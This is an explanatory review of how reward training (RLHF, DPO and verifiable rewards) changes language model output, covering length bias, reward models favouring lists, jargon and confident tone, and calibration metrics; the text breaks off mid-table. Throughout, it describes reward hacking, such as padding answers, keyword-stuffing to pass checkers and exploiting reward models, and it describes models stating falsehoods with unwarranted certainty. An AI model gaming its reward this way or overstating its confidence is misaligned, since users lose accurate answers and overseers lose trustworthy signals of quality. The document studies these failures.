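# How reward training changes the way language models reason: trace style, verbosity, false confidence and over-refusal

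## How training by reward works and which text it rewards

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, and it writes by choosing one piece after another. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then train it further to write what they want. Much of this second phase is training by reward, in which the model writes responses, a person or program scores them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores come from human preferences, from models trained to predict those preferences, or from programs that check whether an answer is correct. This training produced the assistants people now use, but researchers have also linked it to padded answers, overstated certainty, refusals of harmless requests and changes in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Which of these side effects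 to expect depends a good deal on where the score comes from and which part of the text it covers.

### One request through the stages

Take a simple request: "A train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:25. How long is the journey?"

In pretraining, the model learns only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the web and from books. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given the train question, it may well write another exam question, such as one about a bus. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a real example. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", named George W. Bush and then went on to mention Jeb Bush, an executive order and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute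 for AI built on Llama 3.1, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example responses. Later work followed the recipe in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). For that paper, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and assembled some 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations of good replies. For the train question, a contractor might write "The journey takes 2 hours and 35 minutes." Training then raises the probability of each token in that sentence. SFT gives the model a reply to copy but no information about which other replies would have been worse.

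In a preference comparison, the fine-tuned model writes several replies to the same request and people rank them. Suppose the request asks how long a trip from 14:50 to 17:25 takes. One reply is just "2 hours 35 minutes." Another reads "From 14:50 to 17:00 is 2 hours 10 minutes, and 25 more makes 2 hours 35 minutes. Have a good trip!" A third gives 3 hours 35 minutes. A labeler might well rank the second reply first, but the ranking doesn't show whether the labeler preferred it for the working or for the good wishes. Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers rank between four and nine replies at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt.

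These pairs train a reward model, a language model whose output layer has given way to one that produces a single number, the score r. The usual assumption, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to choices like this:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability. Here z is the difference between two replies' scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. If the scores are equal, each reply is predicted to win half the time. A reply that leads by one point is predicted to win 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points, 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The fit is loose because people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time,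 and that reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside the training group with just under 70% accuracy.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model receives new prompts (31,000 in the OpenAI work, with no human labels), writes a response to each, and gets one score for the whole response. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then changes the model's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more likely. In the train example, the cheerful reply with the working might score 1.3 and the bare one 1.2, so over many updates the model writes more cheerful replies. The whole procedure, from comparisons to reinforcement learning, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labelers, whose preferences the procedure is designed to satisfy, preferred the outputs of the largest resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of its base model, GPT-3, 85% of the time.

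### The objective, and what a small bias does to it

If training pursued the score and nothing else, the model would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge for distance from the starting model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective, for a request x and a response y, as

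maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. To calculate it, researchers divide each response's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, take the logarithm, and average the results over many responses written by the trained model. The divergence is zero when both models give every response the same probability, and it is large when the trained model regularly writes things that the starting model would hardly ever write. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was fitted on, and without the penalty the trained model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

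The penalty strongly discourages text that the starting model almost never produces, such as gibberish, but does little to stop training from exaggerating habits the model already has. If half of the starting model's replies end with a friendly line, making every reply end that way adds only about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the divergence. With β at 0.05, that lowers the reward by 0.035 points.

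The objective has an exact solution, which shows how far such a drift can go:

optimal probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

Z(x) only rescales the results so that they add up to one. The exponential changes the relative odds of replies, and dividing by a small β inside it can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in odds. Suppose that the reward model gives replies with a friendly closing line 0.1 points more than otherwise identical replies without one. This bias would mean that people pick the friendly version 52.5% of the time, which is barely a preference. But with β at 0.05, the odds of the friendly version go up by a factor of exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. If the starting model wrote such a line in half its replies, the optimal model writes it in 88% of them. With β at 0.02, the factor is about 148 and the share passes 99%. These settings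 are realistic, since *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on the Allen Institute's models, lists β values from 0.05 down to 0.01 for its trials against a learned reward model.

So a slight human preference can become something the model nearly always does, provided the reward model's bias is consistent. Random errors raise some replies' scores and lower others', but over many requests they favour no particular trait. A consistent bias towards one trait rewards it on the train question, on a medical query and on a request for a poem. Length is the best-documented example.

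The formula describes the end point of a perfect optimisation, and real training stops well before that. The *Tulu 3* team kept a checkpoint from before the end of each of its final reinforcement learning runs. The scale of r also differs between reward models, so a β of 0.05 does not mean the same thing for all of them. The formula is a guide to which way behaviour moves and how little it takes to move it, but I would not read the 88% as a forecast.

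Reward hacking occurs when a model gains reward without gaining the quality that the reward was meant to track. The model doesn't need to intend this. A reward model is a proxy for human judgement, which is itself a proxy for what is useful or true, and optimisation favours outputs that score well because of errors in these proxies. The friendly line is a harmless example, but an incorrect answer that persuades labelers would be worse.

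### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues noticed that, given the starting model and a trained model, one can solve for the reward that would make the trained model optimal. That reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the request. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two replies to the same request, the extra term cancels, leaving a loss that developers can compute directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. DPO minimises this loss by raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with larger adjustments where the model currently ranks the pair wrongly. The model writes nothing new during training, and no reinforcement learning takes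 place. In a comparison by the *Tulu 3* team, DPO took about 4 hours on one machine and PPO took roughly 28 hours on two, for similar average scores. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO still has the same objective, with the starting model as the anchor. If labelers slightly prefer friendly closings, DPO can amplify that preference just as a reward model would.

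### Rewards from checking the answer

The train question has a correct answer that a short program can check. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced in *Tulu 3*, keeps the objective above but replaces the reward model with such a program. In *Tulu 3*, a response gets 10 points if it passes the check and none otherwise. The roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems from two datasets and instructions with constraints that code can test. For the mathematics problems, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one.

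Under this reward, the bare "2 hours 35 minutes" and the chatty version with the good wishes score the same, and the polite reply with the wrong time scores zero. In the formula for the optimum, all correct responses therefore get the same multiplier, so their probabilities relative to one another stay the same as in the starting model. RLVR doesn't reward a style because people like it, but a style can still spread if responses written in it are more often correct, or through accidents of the training process.

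*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, showed how much this reward can do without supervised fine-tuning. The team trained a base model directly with rewards for correct answers and for a prescribed layout. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The penalty for moving away from the reference model was weak, with a KL coefficient of only 0.001, and every 400 steps the team replaced the reference with the latest version of the trained model, which let it move further from the base model.

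They declined to use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. Checking programs are harder to exploit, but they are proxies too. If a constraint requires a reply to contain the word "platform" three times, "platform platform platform" passes. *Tulu 3* also reports over-optimisation with verifiable rewards. At lower values of β, the model moved further from its starting point, and its average score across all evaluations usually fell.

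Preference rewards and correctness rewards improve different scores, as DeepSeek's results for each training stage suggest. DeepSeek trained the full R1 model in four stages: supervised fine-tuning on a small set of examples, reinforcement learning on reasoning with rule-based rewards, more fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with both rule-based and preference-based rewards. The reasoning stage raised the AIME score from 59.0 to 74.0 and the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of user preference, from 50.1 to 55.8. The last stage raised AlpacaEval from 62.1 to 87.6 but AIME by less than two points. The comparison is rough because the last stage used both kinds of reward and most of the gain in mathematics had already happened. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure led to reward hacking.

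Lambert notes that people use "RLHF" loosely for several overlapping methods, so a claim that "RLHF makes models do X" may rest on a model trained with both kinds of reward, or only the second. Strictly, RLHF requires a reward learned from preferences, but those preferences may not come directly from people. For R1's helpfulness reward, an earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair of responses four times and supplied all 66,000 preference pairs. Lambert also describes a more complicated recipe, common in 2026, in which a laboratory trains several specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then trains one final model to match them all. Tracing a habit of that final model to a single reward is hard without a controlled experiment.

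### The reasoning trace and the answer

Reasoning models such as R1 first write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, in which they work on the problem, and then write the final answer for the user. In R1, a pair of tags marks where the trace begins and ends, and the model received part of its training reward for using them. For the train question, the model might use the trace to try subtracting 14:50 from 17:25 digit by digit, notice that this fails, and count forward to 17:00 instead. The final answer would be a single sentence.

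When a model writes a reasoning trace and a final summary, a reward can apply to either or both. R1's helpfulness reward model scores only the summary, because the developers wanted to interfere less with the reasoning. Its safety reward model scores the trace and the summary together. DeepSeek also added a reward, applied only to the trace, for the proportion of words in the target language, because earlier versions mixed English and Chinese. This reward made the traces easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

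Process rewards grade the reasoning step by step. Lambert describes the common form, a reward model that labels each step correct, neutral or incorrect. The step "From 14:50 to 17:00 is 2 hours 10 minutes" would get its own label, regardless of the steps that followed. An outcome reward depends only on the result, so a solution that reaches the correct answer of 2 hours 35 minutes through two errors that cancel gets full credit.

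| Training method | Who or what judges | The reasoning trace | The final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Whoever writes or selects the examples | The model copies it token by token, if the examples include one | The model copies it token by token |
| RLHF | A reward model fitted to preferences | Varies: R1's helpfulness model ignores it, its safety model scores it | One score for the whole text |
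| RLVR | A checking program | No score, apart from rules on layout or language | Correct or incorrect |
| Process rewards | A model, or people, grading steps | A score for each step | A score as the last step, or a separate check |

The model produces the trace and answer as one continuous text, so a reward for the answer also changes the probabilities of the trace tokens that led to it, even where the table lists "No score" for the trace. Scoring the trace does not guarantee that it reports how the model reached its answer.

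Many models have no separate trace. InstructGPT and the Tülu 3 models had none, and the Tülu 3 models worked through mathematics problems in the body of the reply. The user reads this working as part of the answer, and a preference judge scores it with everything else. In the train example, the line about 14:50 to 17:00 is both a step in the calculation and part of a labeler's impression of the reply, and a single score cannot separate the two.

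## Why preference training makes answers longer

In the train example, the line about 14:50 to 17:00 lets a reader check the calculation, while the wish for a good trip only takes up space. Verbosity is length that adds no quality, so a reader who got the shorter version would lose nothing. Whether a detail is useful depends on the request, since the working helps a pupil learning to subtract times but slows down someone rushing to catch the train. A token count can't distinguish useful detail from verbosity because both make the reply longer. Much of the disagreement about verbosity stems from differences in how well researchers held content fixed while they varied length.

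A judge, human or model, has a length bias if it favours the longer of two equally good answers. Training can amplify this bias, just as it can amplify the slight preference for friendly closing lines. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. To reproduce those choices, a reward model has to score the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, points higher. With β at 0.1, the optimum formula from the previous section then multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that initially gives the longer answer 50% of the time would end up giving it 98% of the time, and one that starts at 10% would end up at 86%.

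### How much of the improvement is length

Researchers had long noticed that answers grew longer during RLHF, and most treated this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT supplied 19,600 examples of long answers to open questions, with human preference labels. Stack supplied 100,000 pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, ranked by upvotes. RLCD supplied 40,000 pairs of assistant replies written by a model, which was given a prompt designed to make one reply in each pair worse, and no human ranked them.

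The team sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bucket before and after PPO. If PPO teaches a model to write better answers, a 150-token answer should score higher after training than an answer of that length did before. On WebGPT, the scores within each bucket hardly changed, which suggests that PPO raised the reward mostly by moving the model from short answers to long ones.

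| Setting | Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over the SFT model, learned reward | Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is not very reliable, because few answers from before and after training fell into the same length buckets. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with three times the KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. The share not due to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Stack's share is probably higher because its starting answers were already close to the length limit, which left little room to increase the reward by writing more.

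The last column of the table comes from a blunter experiment. The team threw away the learned reward model and paid the policy for length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

Here L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward peaks at the target and falls on either side, and it does not depend on the answer's content. Models trained with this reward beat the SFT model about as often as models trained on human preferences, upvotes or synthetic comparisons did.

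The judge in these contests was a set of prompted OpenAI models, and Singhal and colleagues warn that it may favour length itself. As a partial check, they drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. These answers were longer than those trained with the length-only reward on WebGPT (141 tokens against 118) and RLCD (117 against 98), but they won only 48% and 52% of the time. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the judge's choices, and training for length must have changed something else too. The team guesses that the KL penalty ruled out repetition and rambling, which left fuller description as the easiest way to reach the target length. When they removed the penalty, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%.

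Although the reward models were trained on thousands of comparisons, this judge rated the policies they produced no higher than policies trained with token count as the reward. That is a serious weakness in the reward models, but it doesn't prove that RLHF adds only padding.

In the preference data, longer answers won only slightly more often than shorter ones, taking 55.7% of the pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Nobody had matched those pairs for quality, so part of the difference may reflect better content. The reward models favoured length much more strongly. Across eight answers to the same request, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs during training. On most pairs, the reward model never became confident. Length is an easy pattern to learn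 when most labels are hard to predict, and the pairs the model did learn with confidence were mostly ones where the longer answer had won. Its confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter answer had won.

Removing preference pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one had mixed results. On WebGPT, it cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length stayed at 0.62. It worked on Stack, where the trained model wrote shorter answers than the SFT model and the judge preferred its answers to standard PPO's 57% of the time.

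### Newer reward models, lists, jargon and vagueness

These were small models from 2023, and developers have since curated their data to counter the bias. But a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), still calls the exploitation of writing style, above all length, the most common form of reward hacking. The bias no longer always favours longer answers, however.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem they collected an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a version of the correct one padded to about 477 words. If a reward model has no length bias, padding the correct answer should not change how often the model prefers it to the incorrect one. An older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance at ordinary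 lengths but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, including some near the top of the public rankings, had the opposite bias, penalizing padded answers so heavily that they scored short incorrect answers above long correct ones. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the curation meant to remove the preference for length.

Even so, one of the overcorrected models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, tended to score longer responses somewhat higher on a broad benchmark (rank correlation 0.27). A reward model can apparently penalise length in arithmetic and reward it elsewhere, so a single figure for its length bias may mislead.

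Reward models can overrate other surface features besides length. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to undo the exaggeration, so that both versions had been through rewriting. They gave the pairs to four reward models, three commercial models acting as judges, and people. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs.

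The reward models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version in 60.1%. Lists were the least worrying feature because people liked them too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. In a sample of the models' training data, people had picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. The models did much worse on jargon and vagueness, contradicting the human majority more than half the time on each. A vague answer in this study mentions many points without committing to any, such as "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health". Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters penalise such claims less because they are harder to prove wrong.

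### Whether people want the extra length

People must often choose long answers because they contain more. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a request to "Explain to me like I'm five", where people usually want the fuller answer, with a question about what gives garlic its spice, where they want the fact. It also reports that, across several online forums, length was more strongly linked to human ratings in some than in others. If raters rewarded only content, it would be misleading to call what reward models learn a length bias.

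Testing this requires pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths, and the human judgements that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected come closest. Averaged over all five features they studied, the exaggerated version had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model, so people slightly disliked the versions that the reward model tended to prefer. The pairs aren't perfectly matched. One of the sample "verbose" answers about exercise adds jogging, cycling and a figure of 30 minutes a day, which a reader might want. But extra content should have made the longer versions more attractive to people, so it doesn't explain why people valued them less than the reward model did. The average also includes features other than length, such as lists and flattery, and 100 pairs per feature is a small sample.

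Other researchers attribute more of the effect to raters. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains verbosity largely by human raters' preference for longer responses. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) cites earlier work in which annotators often preferred the longer text even when the content was the same. It remains unsettled whether raters like padding itself.

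If good answers in the training data tend to be long, a reward model can predict the raters' choices from length without measuring what made the answers good. The policy can then raise its reward by adding words, which is easier than adding substance. So even if raters chose longer answers because they were better, the trained model's longer answers may not be better. The raters' reasons would still count against any remedy that treats all length as waste.

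### Comparing answers at equal length

A judge that favors long answers will give lower scores to any method that succeeds in shortening them. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge model compares each answer with one from a reference model. Chen and colleagues point out that some open models climbed its rankings by writing more. In 2024, Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto published a length-controlled version. It fits a statistical model of the judge's verdicts, with the difference in length as one of the predictors, then sets that difference to zero to estimate how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. Among the models Kim and colleagues tested, one with only supervised fine-tuning won 25.7% of its comparisons before the correction and 17.0% after it.

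Chen and colleagues instead trained many versions of each model under different settings, plotted score against average length, and counted a method as better only if it scored higher at the same length. Their approach needs no statistical model of the judge, but it requires many training runs.

Both methods correct only for length. A judge that overrates vague answers will still overrate them when answers are equally long, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that commercial model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

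### Taking length out of the reward

ODIN, a method proposed by Chen and colleagues, gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training fits the sum of the two scores to the raters' choices. One extra loss term pushes the length score to correlate with token count and the quality score not to, and another keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. The developers discard the length score before reinforcement learning. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.451 to −0.03, while accuracy on human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

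That overall accuracy doesn't show how strong the original bias was. The ordinary reward model agreed with raters 86.8% of the time when they had preferred the longer response, but only 39.3% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. With ODIN the figures were 82.4% and 45.4%, so even the corrected model did worse than guessing when raters had preferred the shorter response. In a small study with eight college students, ODIN's policies still beat policies trained with a length penalty at similar average lengths, most clearly where answers were longest.

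Kim and colleagues change the training data instead. They take nearly 50,000 pairs in which the original reward model scored the longer answer higher, and have a language model rewrite one answer in each pair to a different length without changing its meaning. If most rewrites of a pair reverse the reward model's preference, they conclude that the preference was due to length. This happened in 47% of the pairs. They then retrain the reward model on the reversed preferences, together with pairs of equally long answers, one of which has had some content removed.

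The policy trained with the new reward model wrote answers 45% shorter than the policy trained with the old one, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. The reward model improved less. Where people had preferred the clearly shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, which is about chance, and it averaged 51% on a general benchmark of paired answers. It seems to have lost a harmful preference for longer answers without becoming good at judging content. These were 3-billion-parameter models, so larger ones may behave differently. Bharadwaj and colleagues got a smaller gain by adding rewritten pairs for their five features to the training data, which reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

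Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal activations without changing the training. They average the activations separately for padded and for concise correct answers, take the difference as the direction that encodes verbosity, and subtract it whenever the model scores a response. When they used the edited reward models to pick the best of 64 candidate answers, length-controlled win rates improved for four of the five models.

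ALBM (adaptive length bias mitigation), from Bu and colleagues, accounts for whether a request calls for a long answer, which none of these methods does. It keeps ODIN's separate scores for quality and length and adds a third output, based only on the request, that sets how much the length score counts. On WebGPT, ALBM predicted 63.2% of human choices, against 62.2% for an ordinary reward model and 57.9% for ODIN. Bu and colleagues also report that ODIN raised the error rate on "length-sensitive" pairs from 19% to 45%. But they defined those pairs by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, without independently judging which requests need detail. Some of that rise therefore follows automatically from removing a preference for length, though this is a weaker explanation for ODIN's lower overall accuracy.

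After reinforcement learning, the ALBM policy's answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 206 for ODIN and 261 for the ordinary policy. GPT-4o preferred ALBM's answers to the ordinary policy's in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 28%, while ODIN narrowly lost to the ordinary policy. Because the ordinary policy wrote the longest answers, a judge's preference for length can't explain ALBM's win, though it could explain part of ALBM's lead over ODIN. Bu and colleagues also report that some combinations of model and data showed no length exploitation in preliminary experiments, so developers should probably check for the bias before correcting it.

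### When a reward for concision removes content

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for every token. Singhal and colleagues tried a version of this in 2023, and in two of their three settings the model then failed to improve its reward at all. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, offer an explanation. If the total reward is quality minus a charge for length, a model can raise the total just by writing less, however bad the answer. In their comparison, task performance deteriorated at every strength of penalty they tried. They multiply instead:

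rescaled reward = reward × 1/(1 + α × length/average length)

The average covers several answers to the same request, and α sets how strongly length affects the reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, an answer with a quality reward of 0 gains nothing from being short. The longer the model's answers to a request tend to be, the larger the length allowance for that request.

A length penalty can also do damage that is harder to notice, by making the model less accurate on factual questions. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a learned reward with no length penalty, a moderate one or a strong one, and repeated each run four times. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, fell from 56% to 41%. Training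 without the penalty left accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the loss.

A developer who checked only multiple-choice questions would have missed this, because scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, didn't change. The model could still recognise correct answers but produced fewer of them when it had no options to choose from. The experiment doesn't show which words went missing or whether they would have contained the facts. Lamparth and colleagues describe the effect as optimisation pressure shifting from length to confident tone, which the next section covers. The choice of reward model may have made the problem worse, because Fein and colleagues, an overlapping team, had found that the same Skywork model already marked down padded mathematics answers.

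More careful corrections can also go wrong. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that estimates the overall relation between length and reward and subtracts it. Across all AlpacaEval requests together, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy's answer is judged against other possible answers to the same request. In those comparisons, all four of the newer reward models they tested favoured shorter answers to AlpacaEval's open-ended requests and longer answers to mathematics problems after the correction.

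## False confidence: when stated certainty exceeds accuracy

The confident tone that Lamparth and colleagues describe doesn't make an answer longer, and a reader can't tell from it whether the model had any grounds for being sure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

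Researchers use "confidence" to mean several things. Token probability is the probability a model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Stated confidence is what the model tells the user, either as a number ("90% sure") or through its wording ("It is definitely", "It may be"). The two can differ, as they probably did in the birthday example. The model stated each date without qualification, which implies complete certainty, but its three different dates in three attempts suggest that it had spread its probability over many dates. Most of the experiments below use stated numbers because they are easy to score, but a model that learns to give better numbers may still write just as assertively.

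### Measuring calibration on ten answers

A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 4 | 67% | 23 points |
| 60% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 35 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

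ECE = 0.6 × |0.67 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.25 − 0.60| = 0.28

Here the ECE equals the difference between the model's average confidence (78%) and its accuracy (50%), because the model is overconfident in both bins. The ECE is never smaller than this difference, and it would be larger if the model were overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others.

The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

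Brier = (4 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² + 1 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.29

Lower is better on both measures. A model that gave every answer 50% confidence would have a perfect ECE of 0 on these questions and a Brier score of 0.25, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The model in the table has an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.5 for the model that always gives 50%, which is the same as guessing.

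### Token probabilities before and after RLHF

The early evidence concerned token probabilities, which were well calibrated in base models and became less so after RLHF (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022; OpenAI, GPT-4 technical report, 2023). *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2025) suggests that RLHF may cause this by sharpening the model's probability distribution.

Pretraining encourages calibration because it scores the model on how well its probabilities fit the text. If a sentence continues one way 60% of the time, the model scores best by giving that continuation a probability of 60%. But suppose the model is then trained on a preference reward. It starts by giving one answer 60% and a rival answer 40%, and the reward model scores the more likely answer 0.1 points higher. With β at 0.05, the optimum formula from the first section raises the more likely answer to 92%.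 Unless the reward model had independent information about the question, that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model can be well calibrated and still state falsehoods. They use the model as a classifier, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the model is well calibrated and there are many more possible false statements than true ones, its error rate when generating text is at least roughly twice its error rate as a classifier. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern that would help the classifier. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

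Reward training begins with a model that already produces plausible errors, and it can make those errors rarer. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF and DPO reduced the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They object that this later training still leaves models guessing when they could admit uncertainty.

### Reward models prefer high numbers

Leng and colleagues compared stated confidence in two pairs of published models, each with one version from before preference training and one from after it. The models answered CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The earlier versions used a wide range of scores, while the versions trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high ones.

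To look for a cause, the team tested the reward models on nearly 3,000 pairs of replies from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. One reply in each pair was marked as better. The team added a prompt explaining a confidence scale and a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the replies. It drew high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. The scores carried no information about the reply. The percentages below come from the team's counts.

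| Reward model | Picks the better reply, no scores added | Prefers the high score on two copies of the better reply | Prefers the high score on two copies of the worse reply | Picks the worse reply when it has the high score and the better one the low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 97% | 87% | 59% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 75% | 60% | 59% | 36% |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 83% | 97% | 94% | 52% |
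| The same model after recalibration | 82% | 64% | 38% | 31% |

The clearest evidence of bias comes from copies of the worse reply, since it is reasonable to prefer high confidence on the better one. Among copies of the worse reply, ArmoRM preferred the one with the high confidence score 87% of the time. The scores could also outweigh the content of the replies. ArmoRM picked the worse reply in 8% of pairs without scores, but in 59% when the scores favored the worse reply. The bias was much weaker in Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a model trained with DPO that Leng and colleagues used as an implicit reward model.

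Raters probably did not teach this preference directly, since preference datasets generally lack stated confidence scores. The reward models may have extended a preference for assertive wording to numerical confidence scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), citing earlier work, reports that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Leng and colleagues did not identify the source of the bias. Whether people also approve more wrong answers when the model sounds sure is a separate question.

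### Correcting the preference reward

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model on replies with random confidence scores, using this loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − log sigmoid(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high))

The loss falls when the reward model scores high confidence above low confidence on the better reply, and low above high on the worse one. The last row of the table shows that the recalibrated model scored low confidence above high on most of the worse replies and picked the better reply almost as often as before.

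PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses its scores. The program removes the confidence line, gets a reward r for the rest of the reply, and adjusts it:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − running average) × (s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and the running average covers earlier rewards. If the average is 1.0, a reply with a reward of 1.5 gets an adjusted reward of 1.9 when the stated confidence is 90% and 1.1 when it is 10%. A reply with a reward of 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90% and 0.9 at 10%.

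Neither method requires labels for which answers are correct. That makes both easy to add to RLHF, but it also ties stated confidence to the reward model's scores. If the reward model overrates a fluent falsehood, both methods will train the language model to be confident in it. PPO-C's adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so the highest reward always comes from claiming either full confidence or none. A model that expects its reply to score above average gets less reward for stating 70% confidence than for stating 100%.

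The team tested two models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, on six datasets, with and without written reasoning before the answer. These are the ECE values for Llama3-8B with written reasoning on three of the datasets. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.

| Training | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
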